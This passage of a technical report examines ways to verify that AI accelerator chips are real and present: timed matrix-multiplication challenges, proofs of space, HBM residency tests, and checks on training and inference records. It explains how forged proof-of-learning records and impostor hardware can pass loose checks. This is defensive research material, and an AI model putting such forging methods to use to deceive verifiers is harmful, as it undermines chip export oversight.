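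Cryptography may let the verifier find the answer with even less computation. Komargodski, Schen and Weinstein (2025), in the first version of *Proofs of Useful Work from Arbitrary Matrix Multiplication*, point to two recent constructions of "trapdoor matrices", one by Vaikuntanathan and Zamir and the other by Braverman and Newman. These matrices look random, but anyone who holds a secret key can multiply them in near-linear time. Komargodski and colleagues set them aside because their own scheme lets the responder choose the matrices. That objection does not apply to a verifier of chips, which chooses the matrices itself. The verifier would still have to deliver them, however, and a seed that generated them would presumably reveal the key. Without a seed, the verifier would have to send gigabytes of data.

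### Rounding

Returning a hash works only if two honest chips produce results identical to the last bit, and floating-point results may differ. The hardware rounds as it adds, so the result depends on the order of the additions, which varies between chips and software libraries. Freivalds' check has the same problem because A(Br) and Cr group the additions differently. Monfared and colleagues suggest either accepting differences below a small tolerance or multiplying modulo a large prime, which avoids rounding.

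A tolerance for rounding error could let a responder use faster, less precise arithmetic. The standard 16-bit format keeps 11 significant bits, while the 8-bit formats keep at most 4 and run about twice as fast on an H100. Switching to 8 bits makes the rounding errors more than 100 times as large, so a check with a carefully set tolerance ought to catch it. It would be harder to catch a responder that reduced precision only by keeping its short running totals in 16 bits instead of 32, which is faster on some gaming cards.

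Using integers removes the need to tolerate rounding differences. The product of two signed 8-bit integers is at most 2¹⁴ in magnitude, so a sum of 32,768 products is at most 2²⁹, which fits in a 32-bit total. Every correct chip then returns identical bits, regardless of the order in which it adds. The verifier can compare hashes or run one round of Freivalds' check modulo a 61-bit prime, with less than one chance in 10¹⁸ of error. However, the test then measures integer speed, which a chip designer may scale differently from the floating-point speed that matters for training.

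### Faster ways to multiply

From a reply, a verifier can infer a minimum speed of W/T, where W is the work that the task really needs. So far W has been n³, but some methods use fewer multiplications. Quanta Magazine's *Mathematicians Inch Closer to Matrix Multiplication Goal* (2021) recounts how Volker Strassen found in 1969 that multiplying two-by-two matrices takes only seven multiplications instead of eight. The entries can themselves be matrices, so the saving repeats at every level, and three levels cut the multiplications to 67% of the ordinary number.

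In practice, the extra additions and memory traffic cancel much of this saving. Komargodski and Weinstein consider the ordinary method the fastest for realistic sizes. A cautious verifier might still allow for two levels of Strassen's method, treat W as about 77% of n³, and accept that a chip with 77% of the required speed could pass.

In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI released a matrix multiplication algorithm whose number of steps grows roughly as n^(9/4). *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) gives an explicit version. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) explains that OpenAI released a preprint in November with a partly machine-checked proof that no method can have a smaller exponent. For n = 32,768, n^(9/4) is about 1.4 × 10¹⁰. If an impostor could multiply in that many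 steps, it would do only about 4.5 times as much work as the verifier's check, and a timing test on one product would be nearly worthless.

That calculation does not carry over to a real chip, because an exponent describes how the number of operations grows as matrices get larger and leaves out constant factors. Komargodski and Weinstein note that people call earlier record-holders "galactic algorithms" for this reason. But the new lower bound doesn't fix W at any particular size either. A verifier's value for W therefore depends on what programmers have achieved on real chips, much as Pioneer's time-optimality did.

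### Three probes on real GPUs

Monfared and colleagues built three arithmetic probes and a test of whether data stays in the GPU's memory. They wanted to estimate how busy a GPU is when neither it nor its host can be trusted, which differs somewhat from exposing a decoy.

In the hash puzzle, the GPU searches for an input whose hash falls below a target. Each attempt succeeds with the same small probability p, so at R attempts per second the average wait is 1/(Rp), but individual waits vary widely. A chip running at the required speed finishes within its average wait on 63% of puzzles, and a chip half as fast finishes within that same time on 39%. The verifier therefore has to add up many waits, and Monfared and colleagues recommend at least 20. The average of 20 waits still has a standard deviation of 22% of the expected wait, so this is a slow way to tell apart chips of similar speed. They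 ran the puzzle on a T4, an older and smaller data-centre GPU, with a hash function that needs a megabyte of memory per thread.

The delay function is much steadier. The GPU starts from a number g and squares it T times modulo a large number N, which gives

y = g^(2^T) mod N

The GPU computes y = g^(2^T) mod N by squaring T times in a row. Each squaring needs the previous result, so extra processors can't shorten the chain. To make checking fast, both sides derive a prime q from a hash, and the GPU also sends π = g^⌊2^T/q⌋ mod N. The verifier computes t = 2^T mod q and checks that π^q × g^t mod N equals y, which holds because 2^T = q⌊2^T/q⌋ + t. A verifier that knows the prime factors of N can use them as a trapdoor to compute y directly, and the challenge message can still be short.

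On the T4, solve times for 256 simultaneous chains clustered tightly and grew almost in proportion to T. But the probe is weak evidence of an accelerator. One chain measures how fast a single core can square, which doesn't require tensor cores and gives a GPU no obvious lead over an ordinary processor. Monfared and colleagues argue that communication between machines would slow down a cluster of ordinary processors, but the chains are independent, so the machines would have hardly anything to communicate.

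The GEMM puzzle was run on an H100 with n = 32,768. The GPU derives two matrices from a seed, multiplies them and hashes the product together with the seed. If the hash isn't below the target, the GPU hashes the current seed to get the next one and tries again. At a difficulty of d, an attempt succeeds with probability 2^(−d), so d = 10 means 1,024 multiplications on average, or about two minutes at the 16-bit rate above. The GPU has to send only the winning product, so at this difficulty it transfers 2.1 gigabytes once per 1,024 multiplications on average.

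Their general protocol has the GPU return a single hash, so the verifier would have to redo the winning multiplication to check it. The detailed GEMM version returns the whole winning matrix, which the verifier can check with Freivalds' algorithm. However, this version has a worse problem if the verifier accepts small rounding differences. A responder can compute one product, change the last bit of its final entry, and hash again. Each such change gives the responder a new attempt at the target and requires only a little hashing, so the responder can win with one multiplication instead of a thousand, and the altered product still passes within the tolerance. Exact arithmetic and more than five rounds of checking would prevent this.

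Monfared and colleagues also ran language models on the GPU during the probes. On the T4, a model using about 2 gigabytes of memory slowed the hash puzzle moderately, and one using about 9 gigabytes slowed it more. The delay functions ran more slowly when a model competed for the GPU's ordinary cores. On the H100, larger models delayed the GEMM puzzle more because both needed the tensor cores. The paper plots the solve times but gives no numbers for the slowdowns.

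Monfared and colleagues use the slowdown as their signal, but it creates doubt for a verifier looking for a missing chip, since a busy H100 and an idle weaker card might take equally long. The operator would probably have to pause other work during the test. It is also unknown how often the probes would fail a genuine chip or pass a substitute. Monfared and colleagues report no error rates and leave the choice of thresholds to future work.

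### Matrix multiplication as mining

The largest trial of challenges like these comes from cryptocurrency. Komargodski and colleagues designed a scheme called cuPOW, in which miners earn rewards by multiplying matrices of their own choosing, ideally ones they needed to multiply anyway. Miners could avoid work by choosing matrices full of zeros, so the scheme first adds noise generated from a seed. Fully random noise would make the task hard, but removing it to recover the useful product would take two more full multiplications. Noise built from two thin strips, 64 entries wide in the later benchmarks, takes little computation to remove. But two such noise matrices also take little computation to multiply together, which helps miners who choose zeros.

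Komargodski and colleagues hash the running totals as well as the result. The GPU splits the matrices into small square blocks and multiplies them in a set order, and the proof depends on every intermediate block. With blocks 64 wide and n = 32,768, there are about 134 million intermediate blocks. Each block of noise looks random by itself, and they conjecture but have not proved that nobody can compute all the intermediate blocks with much less than the full work.

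A verifier testing chips chooses the matrices itself, so it doesn't need the noise, but it would still benefit from hashing the running totals. An impostor couldn't directly use Strassen's method on the whole matrices, because that method never produces those totals. The full cuPOW scheme, including the noise, took 7.8% to 34.3% longer than NVIDIA's library on five matrix shapes from real language models. It works on integers, and Komargodski and Weinstein list floating point as an open problem.

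In the basic scheme, the verifier repeats the whole computation. Checking takes little computation if each intermediate block counts as a separate lottery ticket, because the verifier then recomputes only a winning block. Pearl, a cryptocurrency that launched on 27 April 2026 according to Philpot (2026), works this way. According to Basu, its miners had the combined power of about 320,000 RTX 3090 gaming cards by June. Basu also confirmed that random matrices pass Pearl's check, which defeats the claim that the work is useful but is not a drawback for a speed test.

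Basu wrote a miner that runs on very different hardware. An AMD MI300X, a data-centre accelerator, processed 10.6 million blocks per second, an RTX 3090 2.85 million, an Apple M2 21,693, and an eight-core server processor 1,283, although a better program would surely have made the server faster. The accelerators were thus hundreds or thousands of times faster than the ordinary processors, but differed much less from one another. When Basu sorted 8,012 miners by speed, the RTX 3090 and the A100 fell into the same band, and a 4090 running at a reduced clock speed was indistinguishable from a 5080. Mining also used only 2.7 to 3.7 gigabytes of memory and less than 30% of the memory bandwidth, so a card with a small fraction of an H100's memory can mine at full speed.

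## How can a challenge show that the memory is really there?

The matrices in Monfared and colleagues' multiplication test fill about 6 gigabytes, so a card with a tenth of an H100's memory could hold them. To test for the rest of the memory, a verifier can have the chip fill it with incompressible data, then set a task that the chip can finish quickly only if it still has the data.

### Filling memory so that nothing else fits

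Perito and Tsudik, in *Secure Code Update for Embedded Devices via Proofs of Secure Erasure*, clear malware from small devices before installing new software by filling their memory with random data. The verifier sends as many random bytes as the device has memory, and the device replies with a hash of them. The hash has to depend on a key that arrives last, because otherwise the device could hash the bytes as they came in and keep none of them. Storing all the bytes leaves no room for malware. This works only if the verifier knows how much memory the device has and nobody helps the device answer. Some later protocols also limit the reply time tightly enough to exclude a distant helper.

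A verifier of AI chips cares more about the memory than the malware, and a correct reply shows that at least N bytes of memory exist somewhere. But sending N bytes to every chip is slow. Over a 10-gigabit connection, 60 gigabytes take 48 seconds, so sending that much to each of 10,000 chips would occupy the connection for five and a half days. In *Proofs of Space*, Dziembowski, Faust and colleagues considered an email provider that deters spammers by making every customer set aside 100 gigabytes of disk. They judged that sending each customer a file of that size would be "pretty much useless in practice".

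### Proofs of space

A proof of space has two phases. In the fill phase, the verifier sends a short seed, which the responder expands into a large file and stores. In the query phase, the verifier asks for a few randomly chosen pieces of the file, and the responder returns each piece with the hashes that connect it to a Merkle root. The verifier can repeat the query phase any number of times. It sends and computes very little in either phase.

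Because the seed is short, a cheater can keep it, delete the file, and rebuild the file whenever a query arrives. No proof of space can prevent this, so the definition requires the cheater either to keep at least a certain amount of storage or to spend at least a certain amount of time on every query phase. Ideally, the minimum storage is close to the size of the whole file, and the minimum time is close to the time it took to fill the file initially.

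Giuseppe Ateniese and colleagues published a different scheme, also called proof of space, at about the same time as Dziembowski's. Ren and Devadas, in *Proof of Space from Stacked Expanders*, call the Ateniese scheme a proof of transient space, because it shows that the responder used the memory once. Dziembowski's is a proof of persistent space, because the verifier can check later that the data are still there.

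Ball and Guan (2026), in *A Complexity-Theoretic Approach to Proofs of Space*, require precisely that the file have a short description that expands into it in some long time T, but that no description much smaller than the file can expand into it within a shorter time t, even with the seed. The verifier then sets its deadline below t. Ball and Guan also gave the first constructions whose security proofs do not treat the hash function as perfectly random, although they aimed for a proof of principle, not a practical protocol.

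One natural choice for the file, a table for undoing a public scrambling rule, fails badly because a device can work out any entry without storing the whole table. Suppose the rule scrambles all the 34-bit numbers, and the entry at position i is the number that the rule turns into i. This table fills 73 gigabytes. However, Dziembowski and colleagues point out that a known method can undo such a rule using storage and time of only about the square root of the number of entries. Here that means roughly 131,000 stored values and as many steps, which take a fraction of a second.

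They use a graph instead. The file consists of numbered pieces called labels, and the responder computes each label by hashing its number together with some of the earlier labels, its predecessors:

label(v) = H(v, labels of v's predecessors)

Cryptographers work out what a cheater needs by playing a pebble game on this graph. A pebble on a node means that the node's label is in memory. The player may put a pebble on a node only if all its predecessors have pebbles, and may remove any pebble to free memory. The cheater begins with pebbles on as many nodes as it has room for. The verifier then names a node at random, and the number of pebbles the cheater must place to reach it is the number of hashes it must compute.

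If the graph is a simple chain, with each label depending only on the one before, the cheater can keep every hundredth label and recompute any missing one with at most 99 hashes. That saves 99% of the memory and adds perhaps some tens of microseconds per query. A good graph has so many cross-connections that, whichever labels the cheater keeps, a missing one depends on a huge number of other missing labels.

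Dziembowski and colleagues proved bounds for two graphs with N nodes. With one, a cheater needs storage proportional to at least N/log N, however long it computes. With the other, it needs either storage proportional to N or a number of hashes proportional to N in every query phase. These bounds omit a large constant factor. Reyzin (2024), in *Proofs of Space with Maximal Hardness*, puts the fraction of the file that the original construction guarantees at no more than 1/512. For a 60-gigabyte file, the proof would exclude only cheaters with less than about 117 megabytes. This is a weakness in what anyone can prove and does not mean that anyone knows how to cheat with so little storage.

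Later designs narrowed the gap. Ren and Devadas built their graph from stacked layers and showed that a cheater who stores a third of the file incurs a large penalty. *Tight Proofs of Space and Replication* (Fisch, 2018) gave a design that can be tuned so that no cheater passes with noticeably less than the full amount of storage. According to Reyzin, however, tightening Fisch's storage bound also reduces the share of the original work that the proof forces a cheater to redo. Reyzin generalised the design and proved that a cheater who saves even a small fraction of the storage must redo almost all the work on some queries. If the cheater drops a fraction ε of the file, at least about ε/2 of the possible queries require this much work. With a tenth of the file missing, the chance that 100 random queries include none of these is at most about 0.6%.

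A cheater could also lie during the fill phase by choosing labels that are easy to store. To limit this, the verifier makes the responder commit to all the labels, then opens some at random together with their predecessors and recomputes the hashes. A few false labels may go undetected, and these are counted in the proofs as free pebbles.

Reyzin's bounds count total hashes, which suits a designer who wants cheating to cost more than buying disk space. A verifier that times responses needs to know how long those hashes take on a chip that computes thousands in parallel. Reyzin leaves that question open for the new construction. The one known design with tight bounds on both storage and parallel time requires too many resources to be practical.

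### Storage over a period

Memory, unlike work, can be reused. Moran and Orlov note in *Simple Proofs of Space-Time and Rational Proofs of Storage* that a machine can pass a proof of space for one identity, then refill the same memory and pass for another, without violating the definition of a proof of space. For accelerators, this is case D, in which one chip answers for many keys.

Moran and Orlov's proof of space-time therefore measures storage multiplied by time, as a cloud provider's bill does: 10 terabytes for two months cost the same as 20 terabytes for one. The responder can still delete the file and recompute it, but this costs more than storing it, so a cheater who cares about money will store it. In earlier schemes, the work of filling the storage grows in step with the size of the file, and if checks come once a month, it may be cheaper to delete the file and recompute it each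 time. Moran and Orlov let the designer increase that work without enlarging the file, which allows weeks between checks.

Filecoin, a cryptocurrency for storage providers, has its own version of proof of space-time, which must also show that time has passed. It uses Fisch's graph and, according to Reyzin, relies partly on the cost of recomputing and partly on how fast the provider has to reply.

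Cost alone would do little to deter smugglers. An accelerator sells for tens of thousands of dollars, so an operator who has diverted one can afford a great deal of recomputation. A challenge for AI chips therefore has to rely mainly on its deadline.

Moran and Orlov's scheme also requires the responder to read its entire table to answer a challenge. This takes about 10 minutes for 100 gigabytes on an ordinary hard drive, and they call it a drawback. The requirement is more useful for checking an accelerator's memory, because the same read would take about 30 milliseconds at the speed of an H100's HBM, and slower memory would take noticeably longer.

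### Capacity and traffic

A disk-scale proof with random queries cannot show that the data is in HBM. If a 60-gigabyte file consists of 32-byte labels, one label and its Merkle hashes come to about a kilobyte, so answering 100 queries means reading about 100 kilobytes. A cheap solid-state drive can do that in a few milliseconds. Dziembowski and colleagues deliberately designed the proof so that honest users could answer with almost no effort. A test for HBM has to make the chip quickly read a large part of its data on every challenge.

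Cryptographers have faced a similar problem in password storage. An attacker who steals a file of hashed passwords can guess the passwords with custom chips, which compute ordinary hashes about 100 times faster than a general-purpose processor. A memory-hard function can't be computed without a lot of memory, which the attacker has to buy even when using custom chips. Colin Percival's scrypt was the first such function, and Argon2 won a public competition for password hashing. To check the result of a memory-hard function, the verifier has to repeat the computation with as much memory as the responder, which a proof of space doesn't require.

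Memory-hardness concerns how much memory a function needs, and the guarantees can be loose. scrypt's proof allows an attacker to use a hundredth of the memory in exchange for a hundred times the computation, and firms already sell custom chips for computing scrypt. Ren and Devadas add that a memory-hard function may need its full memory only briefly and then run for a long time with little. It may also read most of its data from the cache and rarely access main memory.

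A bandwidth-hard function requires traffic to and from memory. Fetching data from outside the chip takes a custom chip about as much energy as it takes an ordinary processor, so a function dominated by such fetches gives the custom chip little energy advantage. Ren and Devadas (2017), in *Bandwidth Hard Functions for ASIC Resistance*, found that scrypt is bandwidth-hard with suitable settings. They also found a function that requires a lot of memory capacity without being bandwidth-hard, so a test of capacity does not automatically test bandwidth.

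A verifier of accelerators wants a bound in seconds instead of energy. If a correct answer requires M bytes to come out of memory, and it arrives after T seconds, the bandwidth B of that memory satisfies

B ≥ M / T

This has the same form as the bound on arithmetic speed, and likewise depends on nobody finding a way to answer with less traffic.

### The residency test on an H100

Monfared and colleagues built a test of this kind to find out whether a large dataset is still in the GPU's own memory.

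1. The GPU sets up 60 gigabytes of random, incompressible data in its HBM, three quarters of the 80 gigabytes on the chip.
2. The verifier waits for a random time between 0 and 120 seconds, so that the operator cannot predict when the GPU will need the data. It then sends fresh random numbers.
3. The GPU combines the data with a mask derived from those numbers, which forces it to go through the dataset.
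4. It runs many copies of Argon2id, a variant of Argon2, with the dataset mixed into the hashing. Each copy makes one pass over 1 mebibyte (about a million bytes) of working memory, and where it reads next depends on its results so far.
5. It hashes all the outputs into one short digest and returns that. The verifier checks the digest and the time, and draws a new waiting time.

Monfared and colleagues ran this test with the data in HBM and again with the data in the host's memory, which the GPU had to read over the PCIe link. In a sample of 550 measurements, the gap was more than 350 milliseconds. That is well over a thousand times SAGE's margin on the A100, which was about a fifth of a millisecond. The two conditions were also clearly distinguishable when they ran the test remotely, and when the GPU touched the data in advance to speed up access.

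They then ran language models on the same H100. The largest, Qwen2.5-72B, needed more memory than was free, so part of the dataset spilled into the host's memory and the replies became visibly slower. An operator could pass the challenge by keeping the dataset in HBM, but then the model would run more slowly.

Monfared and colleagues suggest adding a fingerprint of the GPU model to stop an operator from passing the dataset to another kind of hardware. The GPU runs a fixed series of neural-network layers, whose rounding errors are the same on every GPU of one model but differ between models. A hash of those errors becomes the key for a mask over the data. The researchers concede that this is "not a secure binding". Since the input is fixed and every H100 makes the same errors, an operator could compute the key once on a real H100 and copy it to another machine.

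Even if the fingerprint worked perfectly, an identical GPU elsewhere could answer the challenge. Monfared and colleagues accept this, but a verifier who wants to know where the chip is cannot accept it, because this is case B.

### How long should 60 gigabytes take to read?

The table gives the shortest time 60 gigabytes could take to cross each path at its full rated speed. The figures are for the faster, socketed version of the H100, a fifth-generation PCIe link, and a server processor with eight channels of DDR5 memory. The last column gives the time for 50 readings in a row.

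| Path | Gigabytes per second | One reading | Fifty readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100's HBM | 3,350 | 0.018 s | 0.9 s |
| Server memory, read by its own processor | 307 | 0.20 s | 9.8 s |
| PCIe link to the GPU | 64 | 0.94 s | 47 s |
| The same link in confidential mode | 4 | 15 s | 12.5 min |
| 10-gigabit network | 1.25 | 48 s | 40 min |

Monfared and colleagues estimate the gap by dividing the size of the dataset by the speed of the PCIe link. With the table's figures, that gives about 0.9 seconds, well above their stated minimum of 350 milliseconds. If the real gap was close to 350 milliseconds, there are two likely explanations. The test may not read the whole dataset, since the link can carry only about 22 gigabytes in that time. Or the run from HBM may itself take about 0.6 seconds, long enough to overlap with much of the transfer.

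If the second explanation is right, the GPU was reading its data at about 100 gigabytes per second, or 3% of what HBM can supply, because it was limited by how fast it could hash. Ordinary server memory can supply data three times as fast, so an impostor using it would fail only if it hashed too slowly, and the test would show little about the memory. In any case, the experiment compares HBM with memory at the far end of a slow link. It does not include a processor reading its own memory, or a graphics card with plenty of fast memory of another type.

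A slow test also lets the operator borrow memory. While the GPU works on the data it has, the link can be bringing in more. If the answer depends on all S bytes of the dataset and has to arrive within T seconds, the responder needs at least

S − B_link × T

bytes of its own, where B_link is the speed of the link. With a limit of 0.6 seconds, a PCIe link can bring in 38 of the 60 gigabytes, and a card with 22 gigabytes might pass. With a limit of 0.1 seconds, it needs about 54. The host's processor may also be able to do part of the task on data in its own memory and send over only a short result. In that case the relevant speed is that of server memory, and even a limit of 0.1 seconds would let the host take over half the dataset.

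The verifier therefore wants each reading to finish in close to 18 milliseconds, but delays over an internet connection could vary by much more than that. So it could ask for many readings in a row, each depending on the result of the one before, much as Pioneer repeats its loop. Fifty readings take at least 0.9 seconds from HBM and almost 10 from server memory, a gap that no ordinary network delay would hide. With a limit of 1 second for all fifty, each reading gets an average of 20 milliseconds, in which the host's processor could read about 6 gigabytes.

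These figures are ideal. A real program would not reach the full speed of HBM, and it must do very little computation on each byte. The GPU in Komargodski and Weinstein's benchmarks hashed about a terabyte per second, less than a third of the rate at which an H100 can read. A randomly weighted sum of the data would take less arithmetic, but the designer would have to make sure the operator cannot compute useful partial sums beforehand.

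### Send the data or grow them from a seed?

If the verifier sends the dataset, the operator cannot rebuild it. The verifier can generate it from a secret key, so it only has to store the key, and it can use the same dataset for many challenges. The 48-second transfer is then needed only once for each chip, and a trusted machine inside the data centre could do it over a faster local network. But the operator can copy the dataset to a disk and load it into a different chip later, so its presence in HBM does not show that the chip is the original one.

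A seed avoids the transfer but reopens the loophole in proofs of space. If the GPU could generate pseudorandom data as fast as it hashes, at a terabyte per second, it could rebuild 60 gigabytes in 60 milliseconds. A card with too little memory could then regenerate the missing data much faster than it could fetch them from the host, and the extra 60 milliseconds would fit easily within a gap of 350 milliseconds in Monfared and colleagues' test.

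The verifier can respond by making the fill slower, which is the purpose of the graphs. A fill that hashes ten times as much data as it leaves behind would take 0.6 seconds at the same speed. Repeated readings also help, because a card that stores nothing has to regenerate the dataset every time. Fifty rounds at 60 milliseconds each take 3 seconds, compared with 0.9 seconds for reading from HBM. That margin is only about threefold, and several cards sharing the work could close it, so a slow fill would still be useful.

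In both versions the verifier has to know the correct digest. A trusted accelerator could compute it in advance by performing the same reads, as it could with matrix products. Merkle openings take less computation to check, but they cover only a few pieces of the data, so they barely test the bandwidth.

The larger burden falls on the operator. Monfared and colleagues found that, over ten minutes, the residency test added negligible power use and hardly slowed a language model running alongside it, because the GPU does nothing for the test between challenges. But the test deliberately takes up a great deal of memory, to make it hard to run a large model in secret. An honest data centre that wants to run large models openly would have little reason to own the chip if it lost 60 of the 80 gigabytes.

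The reservation provides evidence against case D. An 80-gigabyte chip cannot hold separate 60-gigabyte datasets for two keys, and swapping one for the other takes about a second over PCIe, or 15 seconds in confidential mode. Challenges at random times would therefore expose a chip answering for several keys, even if the verifier never tested two keys at once. However, the dataset has to be more than half the size of the largest memory the operator might use. An AMD MI300X, for example, has 192 gigabytes and could hold three 60-gigabyte datasets.

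Alternatively, the GPU could fill its memory only for the test. It would move its current work to the host, fill its memory, answer the challenge and move the work back. The two moves take about 2 seconds for 60 gigabytes, or 30 seconds in confidential mode, so a daily test would use almost none of the GPU's time. But one chip could then answer for several keys by refilling its memory for each in turn. The verifier would have to challenge all the keys at the same moment to catch this.

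## Can ordinary AI training or inference serve as the proof?

Multiplying random matrices and storing random data take up machine time and produce nothing the operator wants. Accelerators spend most of their time training AI models or running them for users (inference), and both already require a lot of arithmetic and memory traffic. If a record of that work could show that a working accelerator had done it, the operator would hardly have to interrupt that work for the test.

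### What a training record contains

Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, in many small steps. In each step the chip runs a batch of examples through the model, works out how each weight should change to reduce the errors (the gradient), and moves the weights a little in that direction. The learning rate sets how far they move. In *Proof-of-Learning*, Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) proposed keeping a log of these steps as evidence that somebody had trained a model. They intended the log for settling disputes over who owns a model and for checking training done on untrusted machines.

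The trainer saves a checkpoint, a copy of the weights, every k steps. It also logs which examples went into each batch, a hash of those examples, and settings such as the learning rate. To check a stretch of the log, the verifier loads the checkpoint W_t, repeats the next k steps and compares its result W′_t+k with the trainer's next checkpoint. It accepts if

d(W′_t+k, W_t+k) ≤ δ

where d is a distance between two sets of weights and δ is the tolerance. To save work, the verifier repeats only the largest changes in each epoch (one full pass through the data), because Jia and colleagues expected forged records to contain unusually large jumps.

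Their own measurements show why the verifier needs a tolerance. They trained a small image classifier for 78,000 steps on CIFAR-10, a standard image dataset. When they repeated single steps, the result differed from the original by about 0.1% of the distance between two independently trained models. When they repeated the whole run with the same starting weights and batches, the difference was about 95%, so the copy was nearly as far from the original as an unrelated model. This happens because rounding depends on the order of additions, and each training step builds on the errors of the one before. Forcing the software to use deterministic operations reduced the whole-run difference to 57%, but slowed training and lowered accuracy by more than a percentage point.

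### Forged records

Jia and colleagues argued that forging a record would take at least as much work as training. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *“Adversarial Examples” for Proof-of-Learning*, found a way that takes less. The forger has the finished model but did not train it. The forger draws random starting weights and rearranges them so that the largest ones sit where the finished model has its largest, which brings them closer to the finished weights. The forger then places checkpoints between the starting and finished weights, each within δ of the last, and finally alters the training pictures, too slightly for anyone to see, until they produce almost no gradient. When the verifier repeats the steps, the weights barely move, so they stay within δ of the next checkpoint.

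On CIFAR-10, slightly more than 1,000 forged steps passed under every distance measure Zhang and colleagues tried. Each step takes about 31 gradient calculations to forge, or roughly 31,000 in total, compared with 78,000 for honest training. The attack also worked on CIFAR-100, a harder set of pictures, and on ten classes from the larger ImageNet collection. Zhang and colleagues then gave the forger a T4 and the honest trainer a V100, a much faster data-centre GPU, and the forgery still took less time, so such a record does not prove that a V100 produced it.

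Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, showed that this attack works only when the verifier's settings are loose. On CIFAR-100, Zhang's group had allowed 100 steps between checkpoints and a tolerance of 0.1, and the forgery failed to converge when Fang and colleagues made both ten times smaller. But they found a simpler attack that works at any setting. The forger places closely spaced checkpoints on a straight line from the starting weights to the final ones and logs a learning rate close to zero. This requires no training, and the logged data can be random. The forgery passed with a tolerance of 0.008, even though the verifier repeated every update.

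A second attack exploited the verifier's practice of checking only the largest updates. In each epoch, the forger made five large, genuine updates, which the verifier then selected for checking, and filled in the rest by interpolating along a straight line.

The tolerance is the deeper problem, because any change smaller than δ can pass, including one that nobody computed. The verifier can't simply lower δ, since honest rounding errors vary with the chip, the software and the stage of training. Fang and colleagues tried a limit that shrinks with the step:

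‖g − g′‖ < min(‖g‖, ‖g′‖)

Here g is the logged change in the weights, g′ is the change the verifier gets, and the bars denote length. If the logged learning rate is close to zero, g′ is too, so the limit is also close to zero and the forgery fails. This limit stopped every attack known at the time. Fang and colleagues could not prove that it would stop future attacks, and they traced the difficulty to open questions about how neural networks learn.

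### Shrinking the tolerance

The alternative is to make honest results agree exactly, so that the verifier needs no tolerance. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, trained in 64-bit arithmetic and rounded each layer's output to 32 bits. Results from two different GPUs then differ only in the last digits, which rounding normally removes. Occasionally a value falls so close to the midpoint between two 32-bit numbers that one GPU rounds up and the other rounds down. The trainer logs which way it rounded in such cases, and the auditor rounds the same way.

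With this method, three types of NVIDIA GPU produced identical weights for an image classifier and for GPT-2, a small language model. The auditor needed at most about 25 corrections per step. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long, and auditing took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long. On an H100, the choice of precision would matter more than the logging, because the chip does 64-bit arithmetic about fifteen times more slowly than 16-bit arithmetic.

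*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) instead fixes the order of the additions, using a library called RepOps that gives bit-identical results on different GPUs. RepOps slowed large matrix multiplications by less than 30%, and training and running a small Llama language model by around 60% on an A100. A client gives the same job to two providers and compares hashes of the results. If the hashes differ, a referee finds the first training step where the providers disagree, then the first operation within that step, and recomputes only that operation. The client gets the right result as long as one provider is honest. This is hard to ensure in a smuggling case, where one operator controls all the chips under test and can have them give the same false answer.

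*OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026), the newest work on training, keeps a tolerance but sets it more carefully, and compares gradients instead of weights. It first runs the declared training on several kinds of GPU to measure how far gradients from honest training differ. It then sets limits for the whole spread of differences, because an average could hide a large change to a few weights. The verifier chooses which stretches to repeat only after the trainer has committed to the record, so the trainer cannot use the trick with the five genuine updates.

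Su and colleagues tested the method on ten GPUs, and it wrongly rejected fewer than 0.5% of honest results. The rate rose to at most 1.1% when they reused the limits for different data or a different verifier's GPU. None of their attacks succeeded, including skipping batches, lowering precision, and an attack designed to stay inside the limits. The original proof-of-learning failed against this last attack even when the verifier had a checkpoint for every step. These are good results, but a 0.5% rate would still mean 50 false alarms in a round of checks on 10,000 honest chips.

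Some checks can catch most kinds of cheating without a rounding tolerance. In *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), a provider that skips training has to invent hashes for work it never did, and these fail to match. Only tampering with the weights has to be distinguished from rounding error, and meaningful tampering changed the output by several orders of magnitude more than rounding did. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) found a similar gap in compressed language models, where legitimate differences between builds and deliberate one-step changes to the weights overlapped in size by only 4% to 8%. That tampering was a fixed kind of change, however, and a forger would look for one that falls within the overlap.

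### Checking inference

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives every possible next token a score ℓ. The software then commonly adds random noise g, multiplied by a setting T called the temperature, and picks the token with the largest ℓ + T × g. In *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025), the provider and the verifier generate the noise from the same seed. If both run the same model, only rounding differences in the scores can then change the choice, and more than 98% of tokens match. Where they differ, the verifier measures how far the provider's token is below its own choice in ℓ + T × g, and averages this over many tokens.

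At a false-positive rate of 1%, this test needed about 300 tokens to expose a provider that had compressed the weights to 4 bits, and 1,000 to 5,000 to expose subtler shortcuts. Hardware differences made the test less sensitive. For one of the three models, honest runs on A100s and H200s (a later version of the H100 with more memory) differed so much that a verifier using the simple average could not detect a change of temperature from 1.0 to 1.1. The verifier could detect the change if it used the same hardware and software as the provider, or if it gave more weight to rare, large gaps. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) uses the same kind of score to catch someone smuggling a model's weights out in its replies, with a false-positive rate of 0.01%. *IMMACULATE* (2026) instead measures how far a reply differs from an idealised run at full precision.

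Checking a text is faster than generating it, because the verifier already has the whole text and can process all tokens at once. Karvonen and colleagues put the speedup at three to five times. They also tested a fingerprint of the model's internal values, which detected 4-bit weights after two tokens. But a provider can write any text and compute the fingerprint afterwards, so the fingerprint does not show that the model generated the text.

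### Whose work was it, and when?

Methods for verifying AI training and inference check whether somebody did a computation correctly. They were not designed to identify the hardware, and most of their progress has come from making results depend less on it. Srivastava and colleagues got the same weights from three types of GPU, and Karvonen and colleagues treated differences between GPUs as noise. Uncorrected rounding errors may still reveal a chip's model, but a verifier who removes them loses that information.

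A record also doesn't show when the work happened. An operator could train on one chip for 100 days, cut the record into 100 pieces, and submit one piece for each of 100 device keys on the same afternoon. This is case D, in which one chip answers for many keys. A decoy with a copied key could sign any of the pieces, which is case A. Jia and colleagues recommend timestamping the record, but a timestamp proves only that the work was finished by then.

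To turn training into a challenge, the verifier has to add a seed and a deadline.

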